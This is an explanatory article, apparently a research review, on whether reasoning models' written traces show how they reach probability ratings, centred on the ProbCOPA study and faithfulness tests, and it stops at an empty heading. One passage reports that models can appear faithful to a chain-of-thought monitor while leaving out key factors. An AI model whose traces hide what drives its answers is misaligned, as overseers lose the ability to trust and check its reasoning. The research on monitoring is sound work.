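# Whether the Chains of Thought of Reasoning Models Show How They Arrive at Probability Judgments

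## Probability judgments, written reasoning and what it would mean for one to show the other

A graded probability judgment is a number on a continuous scale, such as 0 to 100, for how likely something is when no single value is provably correct. For example, if there was an accident on the highway, it is likely that traffic was worse than usual, but not certain, because perhaps everyone heard the news and took another road. Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* to introduce ProbCOPA, a dataset of 210 everyday inferences that people and language models rated. Many current language models write out reasoning before they give a number such as 80. This reasoning looks like a record of how the model reached 80, and researchers have tested whether it is one by reading it, deleting it, editing it and examining the network's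 internal activity.

### How a reasoning model produces a number

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write intermediate text before its final answer. This text is the trace, which many papers call a chain of thought or a reasoning chain.

The model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the prompt, it computes a probability for every possible next token. A sampling step draws one, and the calculation repeats with that token added to the end of the input. The model generates the trace this way, then a marker that closes it, then the figure. *Position* (2026), a paper on training models for self-consistency, describes the trace as a sample from P(trace | prompt) and the answer as a sample from P(answer | prompt, trace). The figure can therefore depend on the prompt directly as well as on the trace. The highway sentence is still part of the input when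 the model writes 80, and the procedure doesn't force the model to derive that number from the trace.

Because sampling is random, one prompt can yield many traces and several different figures. The overall chance of an 80 is a sum over all the traces the model might write:

P(80 | prompt) = Σ P(trace | prompt) × P(80 | prompt, trace)

Nobody can compute this sum in full, so researchers estimate it from rollouts, which are completions sampled from a given starting text. Kamath and colleagues drew 30 rollouts per item from each model. They prompted the models for a value between 0 (definitely not the effect) and 100 (definitely the effect) and included a scale in words, on which 51 to 65 is "somewhat likely", 66 to 84 is "likely" and 85 to 94 is "highly likely".

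Training gives only a weak reason to expect the trace to be an accurate record of the model's computation. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1. An early variant, R1-Zero, learned by reinforcement learning alone. It attempted problems and received rewards for correct answers and for the required format. For R1 itself, the company added example traces to imitate, a reward for keeping to one language and, for general requests, reward models that had learned to score responses. These rewards favour text that leads to good answers, but none of them measures whether the text describes the computation inside the network. Reinforcement learning for reasoning models also relies mostly on mathematics and coding tasks, where a program can check the result, whereas the highway question has no result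 to check.

### Event likelihood and answer confidence

A model's probability can mean two things. *Event likelihood* is the model's stated probability that something in the world happens or is true, such as the 80 for worse traffic. *Answer confidence* is the model's stated probability that its own answer is correct. For example, a model gives an answer confidence when it names Canberra as the capital of Australia and adds that it is 95% sure.

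For a yes-or-no question, one can convert between event likelihood and confidence in an answer. An event likelihood of 20% amounts to the answer "no" with 80% confidence. The conversion fails for the highway item if one treats the number itself as the answer, because there is no answer key against which to check 80. One could still ask how firm the 80 is, and whether it stands for "75 to 85" or "50 to 95". Kamath and colleagues deliberately leave out this further quantity.

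Studies usually measure only one of these quantities, and a finding about how models write up their confidence may not hold for how they write up the chance of an event. A trace that supports 95% confidence in Canberra is about the model's own knowledge, while a trace that supports an 80% chance of worse traffic is about roads and drivers. A few studies follow more than one quantity. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) compares changes in a model's stated forecast with changes in the estimate of a probe, a small classifier that estimates correctness from the model's internal activations.

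### No derivation to check against

In mathematics, a reader can sometimes tell that an answer did not come from a particular line of the trace. For example, the trace may contain the line 17 × 6 = 112 before the model gives the correct answer, 102. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) points out that forecasts cannot be checked this way, because there is no correct path of reasoning to compare the trace with. In that paper, models answered forecasting questions about the period before their knowledge ends, with instructions to set later knowledge aside. Reasoning models showed the largest gap between simulated and true ignorance, even though their traces looked the cleanest. A clean trace was therefore not evidence that the forecast came from the considerations in it.

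A further difficulty with the highway item is that a trace can list relevant considerations without weighting them. It might note that accidents close lanes, that cars back up behind them, and that a minor collision may clear within minutes, but these considerations support 65 and 80 equally well. Even if the trace ends with the word "likely", the scale above narrows the answer only to the 19 whole numbers from 66 to 84.

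Researchers therefore compare the numbers with something outside the trace, usually other people's ratings or what later happened. Two measures recur.

*Spearman's correlation* (ρ) measures how closely two lists agree on the order of the same items. Suppose people rate four items at 20, 55, 70 and 95, and a model rates them at 5, 80, 75 and 98. The people's ranks are 1, 2, 3, 4 and the model's are 1, 3, 2, 4. With no ties, ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference in rank for each item and n is the number of items. Here Σd² is 2 and n is 4, so ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. Because ρ depends only on order, halving all the model's ratings would leave it at 0.8. A value of 1 means identical order, −1 means reversed order, and values near 0 mean no consistent relation between the orders. When Kamath and colleagues had new participants rate 30 of their items, the new average ratings correlated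 with the original ones at 0.98. Across all items, the correlation between the spread of people's ratings and the time they took was 0.31, which the researchers call weak.

The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the stated probability, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A model that gives 0.8 to an event that happens and 0.6 to one that does not scores ((0.8 − 1)² + (0.6 − 0)²) / 2 = (0.04 + 0.36) / 2 = 0.20. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25. The score can be computed only for events whose outcomes become known, so it cannot be applied to the highway sentence, which describes no particular accident. It also measures only the accuracy of the probabilities, so a model can score well even if its traces have little to do with its forecasts.

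### Influence, disclosure and sufficiency

*Faithfulness* is the degree to which a trace reflects the computation behind an answer. Published tests of faithfulness measure different things, three of which are useful to separate when the answer is a probability. *Influence* means that the trace causally affects the final number. *Disclosure* means that the trace mentions the things that affected the number. *Sufficiency* means that the trace contains enough information for a reader to recover the number.

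The highway item shows how they can differ. Suppose the prompt also contains a remark that an earlier respondent answered 90, and this remark moves the centre of the model's answers from 70 to 80. Tests with hints planted in prompts use this design. The following are some traces the model might write.

One trace discusses closed lanes and slow recovery vehicles but does not mention the earlier respondent. To test the trace's influence, researchers empty the reasoning and make the model answer anyway. This *forced answer* is 60 instead of 80, so the trace has influence. It lacks disclosure because it omits the remark, and it lacks sufficiency because a reader who saw only the trace could defend 70 or 90.

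A different trace notes that an earlier respondent chose 90 and treats this as a reason to go higher, so disclosure holds. But suppose the forced answer is also 80, which means the text made no difference. A reader also can't work out from "higher" how far to go.

The trace could instead leave out the remark, mention some closed lanes and end with "roughly 80". Any reader can recover the number, but if the forced answer is again 80, the trace neither changed the number nor named what did. If researchers test sufficiency without removing the figures from the trace, they measure only whether the model copied its own last line.

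If a model gives the same probability when it is made to answer without its trace, that does not prove it ignores the trace, since it may be able to reach that probability either through the text or directly from the prompt. Replacing the trace with a different one can reveal a dependence that deleting it does not. All these comparisons need many rollouts per condition, because two samples from the same prompt can differ by chance.

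Work outside probability judgments suggests that a trace's influence on the answer and its usefulness to a monitor can differ in practice. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes research that tested influence by cutting traces short, inserting mistakes and paraphrasing the text. It also describes research on whether a trace helps someone monitoring the model, which found that models can appear faithful while leaving out key factors. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) examined models after training for shorter traces. Their faithfulness scores mostly fell, but they acknowledged biasing factors in the prompt about as often as before.

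Sufficiency also depends on the reader. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) argues that a monitor may fail even when the model's activations strongly represent the reasoning in the trace, because the task is too hard for that monitor. It recommends reporting results relative to a specified monitor and baseline. Similarly, a reader who knows how often highway accidents cause jams may recover an 80 from the text when another reader fails, and that success comes partly from what the reader already knew.

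### The older debate about people's reports

Psychologists argued over a similar problem in people decades earlier. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, concluded that people often cannot report accurately what influenced their judgments. In one study, 52 passersby examined four identical pairs of stockings and chose the best. They chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody mentioned position when explaining the choice, and when asked directly, nearly everyone denied that it had influenced them.

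In another study in the same article, sixty students made numerical estimates of the average behaviour of participants in three experiments. Some of them first learned how one "randomly chosen" participant had behaved. This anchor pulled the estimates strongly in some experiments and not at all in others, but the students reported relying on it moderately every time.

Nisbett and Wilson explain such results by proposing that people base their reports on theories about what plausibly causes what. When the real cause is prominent and plausible, people report it correctly, but not because they observed the process. Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, which is a reason not to generalise from the error rate. But they say their own predictions of the effects were no more accurate than the participants' reports.

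Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, replied that much depends on when and how one asks. A person who thinks aloud during a task voices information that is in short-term memory. A person who must explain a choice afterwards may be asked for information they never attended to, and so have to infer it instead of remembering it. Ericsson and Simon treated even think-aloud reports as data that a theory of the underlying process has to account for, like eye movements or response times.

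A trace resembles a think-aloud report in that it comes before the answer. But the think-aloud reports that most interested Ericsson and Simon are by-products of thinking that would run much the same without them, whereas a trace becomes input to the model and can change what it produces next. Their case for think-aloud reports also rests on a theory of human short-term memory, and the timing of a trace alone does not establish a similar theory for language models.

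### Traces and trace summaries

The access a developer gives researchers determines which of these questions they can study. With an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, they can read the whole trace, cut or rewrite it, run the model again and record its activations. Marjanović and colleagues describe DeepSeek-R1 as the first highly capable reasoning model to allow all this. OpenAI had withheld the traces of its earlier model, o1. Later models with open traces include Qwen3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss.

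Developers of closed models often release only a *trace summary*, a shortened rewriting of the trace. According to Anthropic's guide for programmers, *Thinking*, no setting returns the raw text, a different model writes the summary, and recent models such as Claude Fable 5.2 omit even the summary unless the user requests it. According to *Reasoning models*, OpenAI provides summaries on request but not the raw tokens, and the reasoning text is also hidden in its newer guide, which covers GPT-6.2 Astra. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes an interface that returns only summaries.

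Researchers cannot use a summary of the reasoning to test whether the reasoning influenced the probability, because the model that gives the answer never receives the summary. They also cannot easily replace the hidden reasoning with their own text. When a user returns a hidden trace in a later turn, Anthropic's server restores the original from an encrypted copy and ignores any text the user has put in its place.

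Disclosure is harder to test from a summary than from the full trace. If the summary mentions the earlier respondent's 90, the trace probably did too, but an omission is weaker evidence because the summarising model may have dropped a passing remark that mattered. Sufficiency is also harder to test, because a reader who cannot recover the 80 from the summary cannot tell whether the missing detail was in the trace. Length is easier to study, since providers report how many tokens the model generated even when they hide the text.

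Those counts can also show that there was no trace to summarise. When Kamath and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.6 on 30 items, every response at low and medium effort had an empty summary and exactly 10 output tokens. At high effort, only about 20% of responses had a summary. They suspect the system classified most of the questions as not needing reasoning and answered them directly. They left the model out of their main analysis.

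## The numbers models give and how they differ from people's

Kamath and colleagues built ProbCOPA, their dataset of everyday inferences, from COPA (Choice of Plausible Alternatives), a 2011 test of commonsense reasoning with 1,000 handwritten items. Each COPA item gives a premise and asks which of two alternatives is more plausible. For example, the premise might be that a drought occurred in the region, and the alternatives that the crops perished or that the water became contaminated. COPA's writers made both alternatives at least slightly plausible, so either one can be paired with the premise to form an inference that is neither certain nor impossible.

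The researchers drew 105 items at random from COPA's test set and split each into two premise-hypothesis pairs, for a total of 210. They used only items about effects because psychologists have repeatedly found complications in how people judge the likelihood of causes.

The raters were 328 native English speakers in the UK, the US and Canada. Each rated up to 30 pairs on a slider from 0 to 100, next to the same verbal scale that the models later received. They first practised on five easy examples with feedback. For example, if someone gave a low rating to the claim that the sidewalk was not fully dry on the morning after heavy rain, the website prompted them to move the slider to between 66 and 99. The main phase had no right or wrong answers. After the researchers removed people who failed more than one attention check, each pair had 25 to 30 ratings.

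Many studies rescale each participant's ratings to remove differences in how people use a scale. Kamath and colleagues kept the raw ratings, because someone who never goes above 95 may mean that no effect is certain. This preserves real differences of opinion, but also any differences in how people use the slider that the practice examples didn't remove.

### What people answered

To measure how widely the ratings of one pair spread, the researchers used *differential entropy*. For ratings with probability density f, it is

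h = −∫ f(x) log f(x) dx

Differential entropy measures how much of the scale the ratings fill, not how far apart they are. If the ratings spread evenly over an interval of width w, then f is 1/w and h is log w. An even spread from 40 to 60 has an entropy of log 20, or about 3.0 with natural logarithms. If half the ratings instead spread evenly between 0 and 5 and the other half between 95 and 100, they cover only 10 points of the scale. The entropy is then lower, at log 10 or about 2.3, although the standard deviation is about eight times as large. Entropy is negative when nearly all the ratings fall within a single point of the scale.

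Over the whole dataset, people's ratings peak at the bottom, middle and top of the scale, with many in between. Similar ratings that Pavlick and Kwiatkowski collected in 2019 for five older inference datasets also had three peaks, but almost no ratings between them.

For individual pairs, the ratings clustered around one value. Kamath and colleagues tested statistically for multiple peaks, and the test did not reject a single peak for any of the 210 pairs. With about 28 ratings per pair, the test could miss a small second group. But if people had clearly split between finding an effect likely and finding it unlikely, the test would probably have detected the split in at least one pair. An average near 50 in ProbCOPA therefore usually comes from people scattered around the middle, whereas in some of the older datasets it could come from one group near 0 and another near 100.

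People agreed most about effects they considered very likely or very unlikely, and least about those in the middle, where they did not agree closely on any pair. The ratings were still highly reproducible. Two new groups of raters gave distributions that did not differ significantly from the original ones. The second group saw wording closer to the models' prompt, and its averages matched the originals almost as closely as the first group's.

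### What the models answered

Kamath and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3, Kimi K2 Thinking, GLM-4.6, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 4.1 Fast. All eight date from 2025, so the results may not hold for current models. Each model rated each pair 30 times at its default temperature, the setting that controls how random the sampling is.

To compare the models' answers with people's, the researchers used the *Wasserstein distance*. It is the smallest average distance by which one must move the values of one distribution to turn it into the other:

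W₁(P, Q) = inf E|x − y|

Here x comes from P, y comes from Q, and the infimum runs over all ways of pairing the two. For two lists of equal length, the distance is the average absolute difference after sorting both lists and pairing them in order. Suppose four people rate a pair at 40, 60, 70 and 90, and a model answers 80 four times. The differences are 40, 20, 10 and 10, so the distance is 20 points. If the model had instead answered 65, the people's average, all four times, the distance would still be 15. A large distance can therefore mean that the model's answers are too high or too low, or that they are too close together.

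The models rarely gave values in the middle of the scale. GPT-5 did so more than the others, but even it seldom answered near 50. For effects that people considered very likely or very unlikely, the models' medians were close to people's. The medians differed more for the pairs in between, where the Wasserstein distances were also largest.

The distance measure itself accounts for part of this pattern. People's answers vary most on the middle pairs, and a model that repeats one number cannot match a wide distribution, even if the number is well chosen. But this doesn't explain why the models' medians also differed from people's. New human raters reproduced the original medians across the whole scale, so the medians for the middle pairs are not inherently unpredictable.

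Kamath and colleagues connect the lack of middle values to earlier findings that models are overconfident. But without outcomes to check the estimates against, the evidence shows only that the models' estimates are more extreme than people's.

The models' answers also varied much less than people's. Gemini 3's 30 answers had a lower entropy than the human ratings on every pair, and the other models almost never exceeded people's entropy. The researchers tried several ways to increase the variation:

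- **Temperature.** On 30 of the pairs, higher temperatures gave more varied answers and brought some models closer to people's distributions. But many responses turned into endless random text with no usable number before any model reached human variability.
- **Personas.** The researchers gave the model a different persona for each sample, such as a 58-year-old factory worker in Detroit who is close to retirement. This sometimes added a little variation, but far less than there is between people.
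- **Pooling.** The combined answers of all the models came closer to people's distributions, but a new group of human raters came closer still.

### Round numbers

The spread may be narrow partly because models use few distinct numbers. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models questions about general knowledge, mathematics and common misconceptions, and had them state their confidence from 0 to 100. Each model's three most frequent values made up between 78% and 92% of its reports. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported exactly 100 in 68% of cases, but was right in only 79% of those. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé found that Qwen3-32B used only eight confidence values on a sentiment classification dataset and reported exactly 95 more than half the time.

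If the familiar 0 to 100 scale caused the rounding, an unfamiliar scale should remove it, so Dai and Wang also used scales such as 0 to 73 and 3 to 38. The table gives the percentage of reports that were multiples of five.

| Model | 0–100 | 0–73 | 3–38 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2 | 76.8 | 58.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.5 | 82.4 | 65.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 88.7 | 71.2 | 59.4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 90.1 | 74.8 | 62.1 |
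| Qwen3-235B | 92.1 | 78.4 | 62.5 |
| Qwen3-30B | 95.3 | 82.6 | 68.4 |
| Even spread over whole numbers | 20.8 | 20.3 | 19.4 |

The unusual scales weakened the rounding, but multiples of five were still at least about three times as common as they would be if the answers were spread evenly. Most of these runs used a temperature of 0, which removes nearly all randomness. At a temperature of 1, 88% of GPT-5.2's reports on the ordinary scale were still multiples of five.

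Dai and Wang suggest that models give round confidences such as 80 because these numbers are frequent in training text. Frequency alone probably doesn't explain it. According to *3, 7, 14, 17, 42 (2026)*, models trained to follow instructions avoid round numbers when asked to pick a number, while base models, which haven't had that training, do not. The same model can thus favour 80 as a confidence and avoid it as an arbitrary choice. Models may have learned to round their confidence from human text, since people do the same.

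Reasoning models seem to round less on average than ordinary chat models, but they vary widely. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked models to guess a person's age at death from their sex and current minimum age, and to state the probability that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. On average, 61% of the reasoning models' probabilities were multiples of five, compared with 91% for the chat models. Among the reasoning models, the figure was 18% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 29% for DeepSeek-R1 and 99% for Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers told the chat models to reason step by step, so written reasoning alone does not explain the difference. Life tables also make it possible to calculate these probabilities, so a trace can arrive at 37% through arithmetic. No similar table exists for questions such as whether crops will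 perish in an unspecified drought.

Rounding complicates the comparison of people and models in ProbCOPA, because people dragged a slider, which can easily stop at 78 or 83, while the models wrote digits. Some of the difference in spread may therefore come from the response format, although slider noise of a few points would not explain why people disagreed so widely about the middle pairs.

Rounding can keep differences between traces from showing up in the answers. If the considerations in one trace support 78 and those in another support 83, the model may write 80 both times. Rounding also makes it easier to guess the number without using the trace. If a model answers 85 in 40% of cases, a reader who always guesses 85 will be right 40% of the time. To pass a test of sufficiency, a trace has to let readers predict the answer more accurately than that.

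### Does more reasoning change the number?

Kamath and colleagues also tested whether the amount of reasoning changed the models' answers. For 30 pairs, they compared each model's median answer at low and high reasoning effort, a setting that affects how long a model reasons. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3, they instead limited the trace to 512 or 4,096 tokens. They estimated the uncertainty of each median by repeatedly resampling the answers, and found no significant difference for any model on any pair.

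This is only weak evidence that the traces lack influence. A model can still write a trace at low effort, so the comparison is between less reasoning and more. A few sentences may be enough to settle a question about a drought. A token limit also has no effect on a trace that would have been shorter anyway.

Medians can also hide changes when answers cluster on round numbers. For example, suppose a model answers 85 in 29 of 30 samples and 75 in one at low effort, then 85 in 16 and 75 in 14 at high effort. The median is 85 both times, but the mean falls from 84.7 to 80.3. However, Kamath and colleagues also saw no meaningful change in the spread of the answers or in their distance from people's, which makes large hidden shifts less likely.

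They contrast their result with that of Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), who found in *Reasoning about Uncertainty* that models become more overconfident with more reasoning. Mei and colleagues asked models to answer questions from five standard benchmarks and state their confidence in each answer. Their main measure was the *expected calibration error*. To calculate it, they grouped answers by stated confidence and averaged the gaps between each group's average confidence and its share of correct answers, weighted by group size. They varied reasoning effort for only two models, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

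Averaged over all the questions, deeper reasoning improved both accuracy and calibration, but the results were mixed across question sets. On difficult graduate-level science questions, accuracy rose and calibration error fell. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, accuracy rose only slightly, and calibration error rose by more than accuracy did.

The clearest evidence that overconfidence grows with reasoning effort comes from questions that the models got wrong at every effort level. Accuracy on these questions is zero, so the calibration error equals the average stated confidence. From low to high effort, that average rose by 7 percentage points for o3-mini but by only 2 for Claude.

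#### Different measures or different tasks

The researchers measured different things, which could explain the conflict. Writing a trace that supports an answer can make the model more confident in that answer. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning (2026)* proposes such a mechanism, in which longer reasoning becomes more internally consistent and the model then reports higher confidence. In ProbCOPA, the number is itself the answer, and the model does not first choose a claim and then justify it.

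But overconfidence can also grow when a model is rating something other than its own answer. Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, asked models to judge how confident experts were in statements about climate and health. Larger reasoning budgets consistently made calibration worse. The longer traces evidently could not supply missing facts, since models that could search for evidence reached 89% accuracy, compared with 49% for reasoning models without search.

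Results differ again for other numerical estimates. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked for population statistics, such as the percentage of Germans who are extremely high in conscientiousness, and for intervals that should contain the true value 95% of the time. Across nine reasoning models, more effort did not consistently improve the estimates or the share of intervals that contained the truth. It widened the intervals relative to the estimates, whereas growing overconfidence would have narrowed them.

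Some models changed much more than these averages show. GPT-5.2's median percentage error fell from 71% at low effort to 37% at high effort, while Claude Opus 4.5's stayed at about 23%. Some comparisons between effort levels are also unreliable because the models did not answer the same questions at each level. At low effort, DeepSeek's reasoning model used up its token budget and gave no valid answer to 89% of the questions.

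Reasoning effort can also affect how well models estimate the likelihood of events. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts (2026)* tested GPT-5.4 on 90 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. A standard agent that reasons and searches the web made markedly worse forecasts at low effort than at higher settings, though effort may also have changed what the agent searched for. *Active probabilistic reasoning in humans and LLMs* separates gathering evidence from combining it, using a task with a known best strategy. Extended reasoning greatly improved how models combined the evidence but only modestly improved how they gathered it.

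The difference in tasks therefore probably explains more of the conflict than the distinction between event likelihood and answer confidence. Extra reasoning can make a difference when a model has several pieces of evidence to combine or an answer to verify. A ProbCOPA pair is just two short sentences, so a model probably runs out of relevant considerations quickly. None of these studies tested this explanation directly, which would require varying one model's reasoning effort while asking for both event likelihood and answer confidence on the same items.

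### A model that answered without visible reasoning

The answers of Claude Opus 4.6, which usually returned no summary of any reasoning, also varied extremely little. At low, medium and high effort, the model gave the median pair the same number in all 30 samples. The average differential entropy was negative at every setting.

The missing summaries are consistent with Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, a guide for programmers, which says that current Claude models determine for each request whether to reason and that no effort level guarantees they will. AWS's *Adaptive thinking*, a guide from Amazon's cloud service that uses Opus 4.6 in its example, says, however, that Claude "will almost always think" at high effort. Most of Opus 4.6's high-effort responses on ProbCOPA do not fit that description.

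Low and medium effort both appear to produce no trace in this model, so changing the effort setting cannot test whether the trace influences its probabilities. The result shows that a model can give stable probabilities for such items without writing any reasoning first, but the other eight models might give different numbers without their traces.

### Whether people's disagreement is the right yardstick

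The spread of human ratings in ProbCOPA comes from 25 to 30 people who each rated a pair once, while the spread of a model's ratings comes from one model answering the same prompt 30 times. *From Ground Truth to Measurement (2026)*, a statistical framework for human labelling, distinguishes differences in what raters believe from inconsistency in how each rater expresses a belief. ProbCOPA's human ratings contain both, and they can't be separated because no participant rated the same pair twice. Repeated samples from one model are more like one person's inconsistency. Pooling different models is closer to asking different people, which may be why pooling helped.

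A fairer comparison would have the same person rate the same pairs several times, with enough time in between to forget the earlier ratings. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, did something similar with the interpretation of texts. An expert reader and three families of models divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labelled the causal function of each one. In runs months apart, the expert divided the myths in much the same places but often changed the labels. The models showed no such consistent pattern. One reader's work on three myths is weak evidence about probabilities, but it suggests that even a careful person would not repeat their ratings exactly, whereas Opus 4.6 nearly did.

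Whether low variation is a fault depends on the purpose. Researchers who want a model to stand in for survey participants need it to reproduce the disagreement between people. *Beyond Hard Labels (2026)* cites research in which the distribution of models' labels only partly matched human disagreement. But someone who wants to know how likely the crops are to perish needs an answer that doesn't change at random. A person who believes the chance is 70% should say 70% each time, even if they know others would say 50%.

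A model could also express disagreement within one response. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation (2025)* points out that a language model can directly give a distribution over labels, while a human annotator usually gives a single label. Kamath and colleagues asked for one number, so their results do not show whether the models could have predicted the spread of people's ratings. This objection applies less to the gap between the medians on the middle pairs, because a median describes the typical answer rather than how much the answers vary.

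Low variation is also weak evidence of whether the trace influenced the number. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models (2026)* raises the possibility that one sample from a reasoning model already captures uncertainty that would appear in other models only over many samples. If 30 traces all cover the same possible outcomes of a drought, each may lead to 75. The model would also answer 75 every time if the number came straight from the prompt and the traces had no effect.

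## What recurs when the traces are read, coded and measured

A model that answers 75 in all 30 samples still writes 30 traces, which may differ. To find out what the traces have in common, researchers divide them into steps, sort the steps into categories and compare the results with the final numbers. In everyday probability judgments, they have found that before settling on a number, the model very often lists other things that could have happened.

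### From a trace to a set of codes

The table shows an invented trace for the highway item, with a code for each sentence.

| Sentence | Code |
|---|---|
| An accident usually blocks a lane, so cars queue behind it. | Reason for the effect |
| But a tow truck may have cleared the road within minutes. | Alternative |
| Some drivers may have heard the news and taken another road. | Alternative |
| Still, most highway accidents slow traffic. | Base rate |
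| I'd say 80. | Number |

A researcher can code one trace from each of many items to see how common a pattern is, or many traces from a single item to see whether the pattern goes with higher or lower probability estimates.

Next, the researcher splits the trace into steps. Sentences are convenient units, but the model could have put the tow truck and the other road into one sentence. A coder who counts sentences would then find one alternative instead of two.

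The categories also need definitions, preferably with examples. The tow truck could be coded as an alternative outcome or only as a circumstance that would make the outcome less likely. "Most highway accidents slow traffic" could be a base rate (a statement of how often something happens in similar cases) or just a rewording of the opening sentence.

A person or another language model then assigns the codes. It's better to hide the final number from the coder, who may read more weight into "still" after seeing that the model answered 80. A second coder repeats the work independently to check that the codes don't depend on who assigned them.

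Finally, the researcher relates the codes to the answers. The trace above becomes one row of data, with two alternatives, one base rate and an answer of 80. This step requires many traces, because a single row cannot show whether the alternatives were related to the answer.

Li, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models*, applied such a procedure to 410,991 sentences from 1,500 responses by 15 models to 100 mathematics problems. Seven of their eight categories, such as planning, exploring and verifying, come from a theory based on videotapes of people thinking aloud while they solved mathematics problems. The researchers added the eighth, for stating the answer.

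People coded 7,067 sentences from responses to nine of the problems. Four language models were then tested as coders. Each received a guidebook, the preceding text and the codes assigned so far, and had to justify every choice. GPT-5 matched the human code for 86% of the sentences, so the researchers used it to code the full set.

Their results also depend heavily on which text the researchers could code. In DeepSeek-R1's full traces, which are open, 9% of tokens went to exploring and 10% to verifying. For OpenAI's o3-mini, the researchers could code only the visible response, where the shares were 1% and 5%. Those shares are close to the ones for GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, but they don't measure how much o3-mini explored in its hidden trace.

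### Whether two coders agree

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of cases in which two coders choose the same category. This can look impressive when one category is very common, because the coders would often agree by chance. *Cohen's kappa* (κ) corrects for that:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of items on which the coders agreed, and pₑ is the share expected if each coder assigned categories at random but at their usual rates. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

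For example, suppose two readers each find alternatives in 90 of 100 traces. Both find them in 84 traces, both find none in 4, and they disagree about the other 12. They agree on 88% of the traces, but they would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.33. If each reader had found alternatives in half the traces, the same 88% agreement would give a kappa of 0.76.

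Coding can give poor results when assigning a category requires interpretation. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2026) tested models on arguments on which formal logic and everyday judgment can differ. In standard logics of obligation, "you ought to recycle the plastic bottle" implies "you ought to recycle the plastic bottle or incinerate it at home", but people would generally reject that conclusion in everyday reasoning.

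Two annotators independently read 34 traces from a Qwen3 reasoning model and 34 from a related model without reasoning training. They labelled the style of each trace as formal, everyday, mixed or undetermined. Agreement between them (kappa) was 0.29 for the reasoning model and 0.15 for the other model. Most disagreements were between "formal" and "mixed".

The bottle example shows why it is hard to give a trace a single label. The model without reasoning training rejected the conclusion partly because burning plastic at home is harmful, but it also mentioned the logical rule that P implies "P or Q". One annotator labeled the trace "everyday" and the other labeled it "mixed".

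The annotators also recorded whether each trace explicitly contained logical expressions, appeals to ordinary interpretation, or statements of uncertainty. Ozeki and colleagues used a fixed rule to rebuild the style labels from these records, which raised kappa to 0.48 for the reasoning model but only to 0.19 for the other. So the annotators often noticed the same things in the reasoning model's traces but summarised them differently.

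These kappas may not hold for other samples, because they come from few traces, which the researchers selected to include both right and wrong answers. They also concern reasoning style, which is probably harder to judge than whether a trace mentions a tow truck. But they are a reason to prefer narrow questions, since two readers are more likely to agree on whether a trace names another outcome than on whether it "weighs alternatives". GPT-5 reached a kappa of about 0.83 with the human coders in the mathematics study, where the units were single sentences and the coder had a detailed guidebook.

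### Models usually list alternatives

Kamath and colleagues read a random sample of 100 traces from their ProbCOPA experiment. In 90 of them, the model explicitly considered alternative scenarios and used them to frame its answer.

In one item, someone's bike had a flat tyre, and the model has to judge how likely it is that the person pumped air into it. Kimi K2 Thinking writes in its trace that this is the most common and logical thing to do, then adds that the person might not fix the tyre at all, replace the tube or the whole tyre, or take the bike to a shop.

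In another item, a girl looked pale, and the task is to judge how likely it is that her father read her a story. In DeepSeek-R1's trace, a parent might do this to comfort a child, but the father might also give her medicine, ask what is wrong, take her to a doctor or just let her rest.

With 90 out of 100 traces in the category, the 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 83% to 94%. This interval accounts only for sampling error, not for mistakes or idiosyncrasies in reading the traces, and Kamath and colleagues do not report a second reader or an agreement figure. Their category also combines whether a trace mentions alternatives, which is easy to check, with whether those alternatives frame the answer, which is harder.

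The wording of the prompt may have encouraged the models to consider alternatives. It contains no instruction to do so, but it describes the hypothesis as a "possible effect" and includes the question of how likely it is to be the effect, which implies that there are others. With a different prompt, the models might consider fewer alternatives.

It is also unclear whether people do the same. The participants gave ratings without written reasons, so there is no reasoning to code. Their practice screen included an instruction to consider other possible effects, so even if they did, they may have been following it.

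Some of these alternatives are compatible with the hypothesis. A cyclist who leaves the tyre flat has not pumped it up, but one who replaces the tube still needs to pump air into the new one. Similarly, the father can give the girl medicine and then read her a story. A list of alternatives therefore does not show how likely each one is or how far it excludes the hypothesis.

Listing alternatives is also too common to explain much about the answers. If nine in ten traces do it, then most traces with very high or very low answers must do it too. Any connection with the answer has to lie in how many alternatives a trace lists or how plausible they are.

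### Whether the alternatives go with the number

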